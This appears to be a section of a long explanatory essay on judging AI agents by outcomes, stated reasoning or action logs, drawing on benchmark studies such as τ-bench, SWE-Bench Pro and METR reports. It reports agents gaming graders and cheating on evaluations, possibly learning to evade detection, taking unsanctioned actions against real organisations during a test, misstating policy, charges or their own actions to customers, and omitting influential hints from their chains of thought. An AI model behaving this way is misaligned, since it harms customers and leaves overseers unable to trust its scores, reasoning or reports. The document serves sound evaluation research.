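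The researchers tested eight models on a sample of 115 cases. They measured what share of the necessary pages each agent visited, and used the model judge to score its reasoning. For the decision, the agent got 1 for the best action, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative and 0 for anything else. If the right action was to deny a fraudulent order, for example, passing it to a human earned 0.8. The average scores across all eight models were:

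| Type of case | Necessary pages visited | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 29.7% | 37.1% | 53.9% |
| Shop refunds and fraud | 37.7% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Forum moderation | 48.7% | 26.2% | 64.9% |

Sakib and colleagues report that the agents' decisions scored higher than their reasoning in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and type of case, though the published results show 21. The gap was widest on the forum. Qwen-3 235B had the highest decision score there, 76.7%, but scored only 30.3% for reasoning.

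For one group of cases, these averages are enough to calculate the minimum share of runs in which a good decision came with poor reasoning. In forum cases that depended on a user's history, agents averaged 5% for reasoning and 70.8% for decisions. With an average of 5%, at most a tenth of the runs could have received half marks or more for reasoning. At least 70.8% of the runs earned some credit for the decision, so at least 60% must have earned that credit while receiving less than half marks for reasoning. Sakib and colleagues conclude that in such cases the agents bypassed the evidence and relied on surface impressions.

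The scoring may exaggerate this gap. An agent that noticed the right evidence but explained it vaguely would get a low reasoning score. An agent could also earn 0.8 for a cautious decision without finding much evidence. Cautious decisions scored at 0.8 contributed 22.4 points of GPT-5.1's 32.4% decision score on shop cases. That score is weak evidence of whether the agent can tell an honest customer from a fraudulent one, though a shop may well want an uncertain agent to ask for help.

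Some agents reasoned well and then made the wrong decision, so someone who judged only their reasoning might have trusted them. In the shop, an agent might correctly identify a fraudulent bank dispute but choose the wrong administrative action. In forum cases that required checking an original source, agents visited 75% of the necessary pages, more than in any other group of forum cases, yet had the lowest decision score, 40.4%. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to agents finding the contradiction but failing to turn it into the appropriate moderation action.

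Improving the reasoning didn't always improve the decisions either. When the researchers gave agents hints about where to look, average reasoning scores rose for all three types of case. Decision scores rose by 11.4 percentage points in the shop and 7.9 on the forum. On Wikipedia, the average decision score did not change, and five of the eight models did worse.

A reader also has to check whether the agent invented any facts, which happened in 12.6% of the study's 2,424 runs. An agent might cite a page it never visited, or give a date or quantity that wasn't on any page it had opened. A reader who sees only the agent's reasons could easily miss this, so they also need the log to score factual correctness.

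In some forum and shop cases, the study also tested appeals by sending the agent a message disputing its decision. When the decision was correct and the appeal was deceptive, the GPT model switched to a wrong decision 60% of the time and Gemini 52%. When the decision was wrong and the appeal contained good evidence, the two models almost never fully corrected the mistake. Some agents admitted the error in conversation but never lifted the ban or issued the refund. A customer who contests a refusal therefore needs someone other than the agent to hear the appeal.

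### Where to spend human attention

In a reply to Ought's essay, Ivan Vendrov suggested that people should perhaps spend their limited time specifying outcomes better rather than supervising complicated processes. Vendrov doubted that a system built from understandable steps would stay easy to understand as it grew. Someone who knows what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs chosen to break them, but Vendrov thought such inputs would probably be easier to find automatically for the trained system.

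The work of scoring reasoning supports this objection. Gritta and colleagues wrote 99 checklist questions for 15 tasks from an existing test, which already had an answer for each task. Sakib and colleagues had to write a justification and a list of supporting facts for every case and have a second person review them. A shop that can write its refund policy in one sentence would probably do better to build a state check and save its staff's reading time for disputed claims.

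Ought's answer for harder tasks, given in its essay, is that people can't fully specify long-term objectives. However long officials spend defining success for a vaccine policy, their measure will leave out some side effects that people would object to, and a capable system trained on it may exploit the omissions. Answering other questions about Ought's work, Stuhlmüller made the related point that smaller tasks are easier to specify than large ones. For example, it is usually clear whether a study was a randomised trial, so developers can collect plenty of feedback on that step and search for inputs that make the system fail.

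This partly answers Vendrov, because people can test the individual steps as thoroughly as an outcome. It doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, since one bad step can spoil it, as GPT-4.1-mini's mistake about the drivers did. But specifying the outcome better wouldn't help a manager who has to decide on a lease this week, because even a perfect definition of a good lease would be no use until the results came in. Someone could check the agent's rent figures and its reading of the contract in an afternoon.

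## The case for judging agents by their recorded actions

A correct database entry doesn't show how an agent arrived at it, and the agent's own explanation may be false. The third position is therefore to judge the agent by the log of its actions. Auditors check company accounts in much the same way, asking for invoices and bank statements as well as the finance director's explanation.

Like Ought, people who hold this view care about how an agent reaches a result, but they want evidence the agent didn't write.

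### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

In *Beyond Task Completion*, published in March 2026, Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel-technology company Amadeus describe a detailed method for judging agents by their recorded actions, which they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They divide an agent's actions into reading (retrieving information, such as an order record), writing (changing something, for example by issuing a refund) and communicating (sending the customer a message).

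An ordinary log of tool calls covers reading and writing, but can't show whether the agent told the customer the truth. The method therefore also uses the agent's messages and the written policy. It treats the messages as conduct to be checked, like a payment, and not as evidence of what the agent did. A judge then makes four comparisons, which would apply to the refund agent as follows:

| Check | What the judge compares | How the refund agent could fail |
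|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the policy | It pays without looking up the delivery date. |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the policy with the policy itself | It tells a customer that loyal customers have 60 days to ask. |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions with the log | It announces a refund but never called the payment tool. |
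| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reports with the replies from its tools | The record shows 12 days since delivery, and it tells the customer 42. |

Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Cao and colleagues add two more, for whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered the customer's questions. They then multiply all six by the benchmark's own verdict, U, which is also 0 or 1:

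$$U' = U \cdot I_{\text{compliance}} \cdot I_{\text{policy}} \cdot I_{\text{execution}} \cdot I_{\text{data}} \cdot I_{\text{wishes}} \cdot I_{\text{questions}}$$

The scores are multiplied, so any violation makes the product zero and voids a success. An agent can't make up for misstating the policy by being fast or polite. Cao and colleagues call every voided success "corrupt", a slightly broader term than rule-breaking, since leaving one question unanswered is enough to void a success.

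The checks would catch some of the refund agent's errors and miss others. In the case of the courier's false date, the agent passes all four checks, although the customer was owed the money. When the agent pays a valid claim under its invented "loyal customer" rule, it fails on policy faithfulness if it told the customer about the rule. It fails on compliance if it never opened the order record, because the shop's policy requires the date to come from there. If it opened the record and mentioned the rule only in its private reasoning, it passes all four checks.

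### Results on τ-bench

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Each model attempted each task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 also served as the judge for the six checks, with access to the policy, the correct answer and the full transcript.

| Model and domain | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate after the checks | Share of successes that were corrupt | pass^4 on τ-bench | pass^4 after the checks |
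|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported were corrupt, and once violations counted, no model's pass^4 was above 24%. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks properly at least once in four attempts but only 24% all four times, so a shop couldn't rely on it to follow the procedure, even though it usually could. A retailer choosing between the other two models by their τ-bench scores would have picked Mistral over Kimi, but Mistral did much worse when violations were included.

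Some of these violations would have cost people money. In one run, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, then charged $209 after the customer agreed. The final booking was the one the test required, so the run received full marks. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed an ordinary membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it transferred the case to a human. That run also received full marks, because the test required only that the agent look up the customer and leave the database unchanged.

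Kimi told one traveller that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the booking system gave 11 p.m. According to Cao and colleagues, the agent had converted the time correctly in its reasoning and made the error only in the message. Someone who judged the run only by its reasoning or only by the booking would have missed the error.

Many of the violations were false statements rather than forbidden acts. In the airline runs, misstatements of policy or data made up 65% of Kimi's violations and 55% of Mistral's, compared with 35% of GPT-5's. Kimi, for example, invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation. A list of tool calls would not have revealed this, so judging agents by their conduct requires keeping their messages as well as their tool calls.

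### Limits of the method

GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its rivals', so the results depend partly on its reliability as a judge. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of its findings by hand and confirmed 134. They also reviewed all 131 airline runs in which it had found a corrupt success, and confirmed 124. Few of the violations it reported were therefore false. But reviewing the runs it flagged can't reveal the violations it missed, so the real share of corrupt successes may be higher. GPT-5's lead could also come partly from judging its own runs less strictly.

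τ-bench has faults too. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered to book her a new flight for $186. The program playing the customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before GPT-5 could make the booking. The judge marked GPT-5 down for not doing what it had promised. But if GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy allowed, τ-bench would have scored the run as a failure because the booking would have changed the database.

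Voiding every success that includes a violation also treats a trivial slip like a serious one. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a more graduated tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then scores how well the agent followed them. In one airline run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. But it also remarked that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", wrote to her in the same messages as its tool calls, and didn't check afterwards that the cancellations had gone through. AgentPex scored the run 85 out of 100, whereas it would get nothing if any violation voided a success.

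The missing check could matter, because a cancellation can fail without an error message, but the remark about the itinerary harmed nobody. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future versions. A shop would have to decide which rules are serious enough to void a refund, and should do so before seeing the scores.

A related danger, which Anthropic warned about, is that a test of the agent's steps will fail an agent for taking a valid but unexpected route. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, try to avoid this by working out the essential steps from a few correct runs. Their program merges the runs into a map of possible paths and looks for the points that every successful path passes through. It treats a search window that appears in every run as essential and a loading screen that appears in only some runs as optional. A new run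 passes if it reaches the essential points in the right order, whatever else it does.

With three correct runs as examples, the program judged all 25 test runs correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate. But the runs all came from one artificial test of a code editor extension. Three examples can also share a step that isn't necessary. If three refund agents all happened to open the customer's address before paying, the program would treat that step as essential.

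Procedure-Aware Evaluation also can't detect bad reasoning that doesn't show in what the agent does or tells the customer, such as the loyalty rule that appears only in the refund agent's private reasoning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording the reasoning as well, which takes extra time and computing. That would help only if the recorded reasoning were accurate, and people turned to the log because they doubted that it was.

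The two policy checks also require a written policy. A company with no set procedure for negotiating leases could still check that its agent had reported the rents accurately, but it couldn't tell from any log whether the agent had given too much weight to a rent from another part of town.

### Four principles of log analysis

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally for reading the record. Several of them work at organisations that test AI systems, including the UK's AI Security Institute. They use "log" to mean the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning, together with the agent's instructions and the grader's verdict. They propose four principles for analysing logs.

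The first step in analyzing an agent's recorded actions is to decide what the analysis is for. It might test whether a score reflects the agent's real ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous along the way. The purpose determines how much proof is needed. A tester who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases. Such cases are rare, so a person can easily check each one that is flagged, and the tester should worry most about missing one. Someone who wants to know which habits lead to success has to keep both false alarms and misses low, because either can distort the answer.

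The second principle is to make sure that the log contains the information needed to answer the question. For example, nobody can tell whether a refund agent broke the policy it was given if the log leaves out that policy. Kirgis and colleagues report that missing information is often what stops an analysis.

Third, testers should check their labels against human judgment. They start with a broad question, such as "did the agent give in to pressure?", and read sample logs to find cases where the answer is unclear. They use these cases to write a rubric with specific conditions. For this question, the rubric requires that the policy forbids what the customer wants, the customer pushes for an exception, and the agent grants it. People should then label a fresh set of logs by hand, so that the testers can measure how many of the cases the rubric flags are real and how many real cases it misses.

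Kirgis and colleagues first excluded the half of τ-bench's airline tasks that they found faulty. They then applied this rubric to 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but the simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often. An airline that expects its customers to argue would want to know that before choosing between the two models.

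The last principle is to measure how the labelled behaviour relates to success. A tester should first count how often it occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat only in runs that they go on to fail, the cheating hasn't inflated their scores. The tester can then calculate a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{behaviour present})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{behaviour absent})}$$

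Suppose the refund agent decides correctly in 90% of the runs in which it opens the order record and 60% of those in which it doesn't. It is right 1.5 times as often when it opens the record, but opening the record may not be the cause of the difference. The agent may be unable to find records for customers who have lost their order numbers, and those customers may also bring harder cases. To find out, the shop would need an experiment, such as supplying the record automatically in a random half of the runs.

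### Two objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a test is to predict what an agent will do later, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the conditions changed slightly. Some coding agents, for instance, have passed a test by finding the maintainers' later fix in the project's history, which won't work on a new bug because nobody has fixed it yet. Some people object that "a win is a win". In their view, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown that it can succeed, and testers shouldn't dictate its method, since they can test separately for costly or dangerous actions. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this objection confuses a test with real use.

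This is a good reply for tests before release. It is weaker for a single live refund that the shop owed and has now paid, because there is nothing left to predict about that payment.

The two sides are also closer than the slogan suggests, because many corrupt successes are bad outcomes for somebody. The customer who agreed to pay $69 and was charged $209 is worse off, and the traveller who expected a 5 p.m. flight would have waited six hours at the airport. Someone who judges agents by outcomes could count both as failures and object that τ-bench checks too few outcomes.

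The disagreement is about runs in which the agent skipped a required step, but everybody got what they were owed and nobody was misled. If a refund agent pays the right customer without verifying her identity, the payment does no harm. But a shop that ignores the omission because the money went to the right person may not learn about the problem until the agent pays an impostor.

The other objection is that log analysis is expensive and can itself be unreliable. Logs can run to a million tokens (short pieces of text), so testers use language models to read them. Those models can also be wrong, so somebody has to check their judgments. A tester with a fixed budget might learn more by spending the money on more tests.

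Kirgis and colleagues claim only that log analysis provides useful information at a reasonable cost, not that it is perfect. They argue that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent may still be a competent grader. They also expect testers to learn more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

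Their own figures support a limited version of this reply. Their human reviewers found faults in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. From logs of failed runs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 23 and 24 of those tasks respectively, but also flagged 12 and 9 that the reviewers considered sound. The models' flags are useful if a person reviews them, but include too many false alarms to be used unchecked.

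The verdict on a run can also depend on what the grader compares the answer with. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) studies agents that receive a wrong result from a faulty calculator. An agent may then use a different number, often the correct one, without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. When that number is correct, a grader that checks it against the correct answer would pass the run, but one that checks it against the calculator's reply would report a discrepancy, even though the agent was right to distrust the tool.

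So the objection is right that logs need interpretation, but some questions about them are easy to settle. Code can check whether the agent called the payment tool, and two people who disagree about it can look at the log. It is harder to judge whether the agent described the policy accurately. In Cao and colleagues' study, some false alarms came from differences in wording, such as when an agent called a fare "forfeited" and the policy's term was "non-refundable". A tester can reduce the problem by using code wherever possible and having people check samples of the rest, including runs in which the judging model found nothing wrong.

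### Requiring observable evidence

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, turned this preference for records into a rule in a framework published in September 2026. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding how much of an agent's work people must review before a company can rely on the agent and its reviewers together. Each company defines a successful run for itself, and can require a proper process as well as a correct result. But any process requirement must rest on "observable execution evidence", such as a tool call, a retrieved source or a change in a database, and not on unrecorded model reasoning.

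Their example is an agent that audits hospital records to determine, among other things, whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan, compare blood tests from before and after it, and check whether the patient was already on dialysis. Under the rule, a hospital could require the agent to look up the patient's dialysis status, because the log would record the lookup, but not merely to "consider" dialysis.

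Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 such cases and found a serious process defect in 21.9% of the 12,000 runs. They then calculated how many cases people would have to review to reach various levels of reliability, assuming that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly. The average was 53.0% of cases when a run needed only the right verdict, and 69.8% when it also had to be free of serious process defects. For two of Google's Gemini Flash models, the stricter standard raised the share of cases needing review from about 38% to 100% at a target of 76% reliability.

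The rule doesn't specify how to treat a recorded chain of thought, though all of its examples are things that somebody could confirm without taking the agent's word. It also can't establish that an agent used what it found. In the forum cases that Sakib and colleagues studied, agents did worst on a group in which they had opened most of the necessary pages. If a shop required its refund agent to open the order record before every payment, the log would prove that the agent had opened the record, but not that it paid because of the delivery date.

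## How outcome checks go wrong

All three positions make some use of outcomes, so it matters how often a pass or a fail is correct. A grader can fail an agent that did the job or pass one that didn't, and testers have found both errors in the best-known tests of agents. The errors don't cancel out, because they affect different runs. The same test may give a careful agent a lower score for following the rules and a full score to an agent that got around them.

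### Good work that fails

When Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults in τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, they started with tasks that almost no agent passed and that stronger models failed relatively often. They judged 25 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Several of these keys required the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not let it cancel, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. Eight tasks gave ambiguous instructions to the program that plays the customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a seat changed the price but not the cabin.

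When Kirgis and colleagues dropped the faulty half of the 50 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They did not repair the faulty tasks, so the new figure doesn't show how the models would have done on sound versions. But the two averages imply that the models averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Those tasks measured little, because even a good agent had almost no chance of passing them reliably.

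An audit that starts from failed runs will mostly find reasons to raise scores. Kirgis and colleagues told the models helping them to skip any run that had passed. Cao and colleagues examined the successful runs on the same airline tasks and found that many were corrupt. τ-bench therefore underestimated what agents could do on some tasks and gave them credit for others they hadn't done properly. Auditors also disagree on some tasks. A team at Amazon flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50.

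CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), the same model scored 95%.

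Kirgis and colleagues attribute a 17% underestimate to overly strict matching of numbers. If they mean percentage points, the other 36 points came from the new scaffold and the remaining repairs. A business using the agent would want to know which problem caused the low score, because a bad grader would mean the agent was working correctly, while a bad scaffold would make it fail on the job until someone changed the scaffold.

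Faulty grading can also favour the wrong agent. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which agents were asked to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. Models such as Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored higher.

Replacing a faulty test doesn't always help. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, a rate it considered relatively low. OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, partly because models had already been exposed to the answers. It recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the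 recommendation.

To reach this figure, OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag 286 suspect tasks. Coding agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, while five engineers reviewed it separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The other 445 tasks did not get this closer review, so some of them may also be broken.

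Some of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed working code. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete code could pass. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Those passes may have come from weak tests, correct guesses at unstated details, or training data that included the real fix.

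### Shortcuts that pass

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report on a search of old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In some runs the agent found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, which they call solution contamination. In others it exploited a gap in the automatic scoring, which they call grader gaming. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on each of two public benchmarks, and in at least 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity test.

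NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, uses "cheating" for any solution that defeats the tester's intent, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or could have known better. Suppose a shop's test treats a complaint as handled once its ticket says "resolved". An agent that changes the ticket without reading the complaint will pass. That pass is equally misleading whether the agent misunderstood the job or knowingly skipped it. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that do the task as intended.

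According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured how often agents cheat by building versions of common benchmarks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in more than half of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the whole scoring program. METR thought it had probably missed some cases. When it searched another model's runs with two methods, it found five cases in total, but only two of them turned up in both searches.

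By June 2026, shortcuts had made one of METR's main measures unreliable for a new model. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers from the same set of runs:

| How METR counts the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
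|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, so it had to rely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

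Newer models may behave better. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But the test covers only one kind of shortcut, and METR had warned in its June evaluation that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean models had learned to evade detection.

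### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers reject

Even when an agent passes a test without cheating, its work may not be good enough to use. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch. It estimates that the maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the passing patches.

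That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. It therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported bug or broke other code, errors the tests are meant to catch. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A user who wants the bug fixed may not mind, but a maintainer may have to read and change the code for years.

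The tests rarely rejected valid patches. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 bugs, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one bug. So SWE-bench Verified seems mainly to have been too lenient, whereas OpenAI found many tests in SWE-Bench Pro too strict.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Better models have since appeared, so the share of rejected patches may now be lower. The models also had one attempt each, without the comments that a human contributor would get and act on, so a company that lets its coding agent respond to a reviewer might see a much smaller gap. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality.

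### Effects that the check leaves out

A state check inspects only what its author chose to include. If the refund test just compares the shop's database with the correct version, it will miss an email in which the agent sends one customer's address to another customer. The author can add outgoing mail to the check, but only if they anticipate this kind of error.

A single score also hides differences between failures. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails because of a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting a branch of a project's code. Both score zero, but an agent that fails because of minor syntax errors 10% of the time might be useful, while one that fails by deleting a branch 1% of the time might not be.

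Outcome checks can miss serious effects. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which some agents with open internet access took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team discovered this after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems. A grader that checked only whether the agents had solved the exercise would have missed those transfers.

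Other effects haven't happened yet when the check runs. A customer whose valid claim the agent refuses may shop elsewhere next year, and badly organised code may work well until somebody has to change it. The shop can look at later records, but complaints will reveal more of the agent's mistaken refusals than its mistaken payments, because people who wrongly lose money complain far more often than people who wrongly receive it. Anthropic likewise notes that user feedback is sparse and skews toward severe problems. To find the mistaken payments, the shop would have to pick paid refunds at random and check them by hand.

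### How many clean runs are enough

Even with a good grader, an outcome check can mislead if testers run the agent too few times. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and varied its instructions, time limit and underlying model, among other things. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on each task. In 42% of the configurations, the agent submitted an answer in some runs and ran out of time in others. The time limits were only 5 to 20 minutes, which probably made the results less stable than they would be in ordinary use. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that testers need about five runs to compare configurations reliably.

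Five runs are far too few to find a rare failure. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the refund agent, if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent with a perfect score on 50 tasks, the size of τ-bench's airline set, could still fail nearly 6% of the time. OpenAI reported a 0% rate for GPT-6 Astra, but if that came from 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. If one run fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

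Errors in the grader make this harder. If the grader has a false positive rate f, it catches only a share 1 − f of the failures, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-f)}$$

A grader that accepts half of all failed runs doubles the number of runs needed, from 3,000 to 6,000. If the grader instead wrongly fails 1% of good runs, a faultless agent will be marked as failing about 30 times in 3,000 runs, and someone has to examine each failure to find out that it is false.

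Repeated runs of the same case may not be independent. A tester might reach 3,000 runs without a failure by running 100 refund cases 30 times each. If the agent's failures depend mostly on the details of the case, such as a parcel arriving in two halves, the repeats add little evidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is then closer to the 3% for 100 runs than to the 0.1% for 3,000. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can also make many runs fail together. Leftover files can raise scores too. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the record of code changes from earlier attempts.

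Anthropic also cautions that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match what users do. A shop that tests its agent on polite customers with complete order numbers learns little about how the agent handles angry customers who have lost theirs. The agent's set-up in testing also has to match its set-up in use. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, the information given to the agent affected the results more than the time limit or the size of the model. If the shop tests the agent with its full refund policy and then deploys it with a summary, the 3,000 clean runs came from a different agent than the one customers use.

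### What better graders can repair

Careful test design can fix many of these faults. For example, a grader can accept rounded numbers, and the instructions can mention everything the grader checks. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that an agent can pass, and keeping only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If no agent passes a task in many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than hard. Several of τ-bench's airline tasks would have failed these checks, as long as the experts had read the policy as well as the answer key.

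Hamin and Edelman recommend preventing shortcuts by closing loopholes, stating clearly what agents may do and searching the logs for cheating. AI has made such audits cheaper. OpenAI found that its agents and engineers broadly agreed about what was wrong with SWE-Bench Pro, though the engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

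Making all the tests looser or stricter won't fix every fault, because a looser test may accept more bad solutions along with more valid ones, and a stricter test may reject more valid solutions along with more bad ones. In SWE-Bench Pro, some tasks had tests that were too loose and others had tests that were too strict, so each faulty test would need its own repair. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that even rigorous testers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will discover, so some repairs will come only after an agent has exploited the fault.

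A grader also can't be more consistent than the standard it applies. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Software that predicted their decisions perfectly would reproduce that inconsistency. The maintainers could write clearer standards, but they would have to agree on them first, and more testing wouldn't produce that agreement.

Even if the shop had more money to check outgoing emails and run thousands of extra tests, it couldn't find out today whether a customer the agent refused this morning will come back next year. The agent's stated reasons are available today, but they may leave out what matters most. In AISI's tests, when models cheated, they often did not reason about it in their chain of thought and did not reliably admit it when asked.

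## Whether stated reasoning shows what drove the action

A reviewer can use an agent's stated reasons to catch a bad decision only if those reasons relate to how the agent made it. If a refund agent refuses a claim because of the customer's surname but writes only about the delivery date, the reviewer will check the date and miss the problem. Researchers can't read enough of a model's computation to compare it with its stated reasoning, so they test faithfulness by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer.

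### The hint test

In the hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

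In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mention hints that change their answers. Both are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some hints attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and others placed it in made-up data attached to the question. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, including a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

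These were multiple-choice quizzes with artificial hints, and Anthropic notes that the questions may have been too easy for the models to need their chains of thought. Anthropic also tested only two models. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

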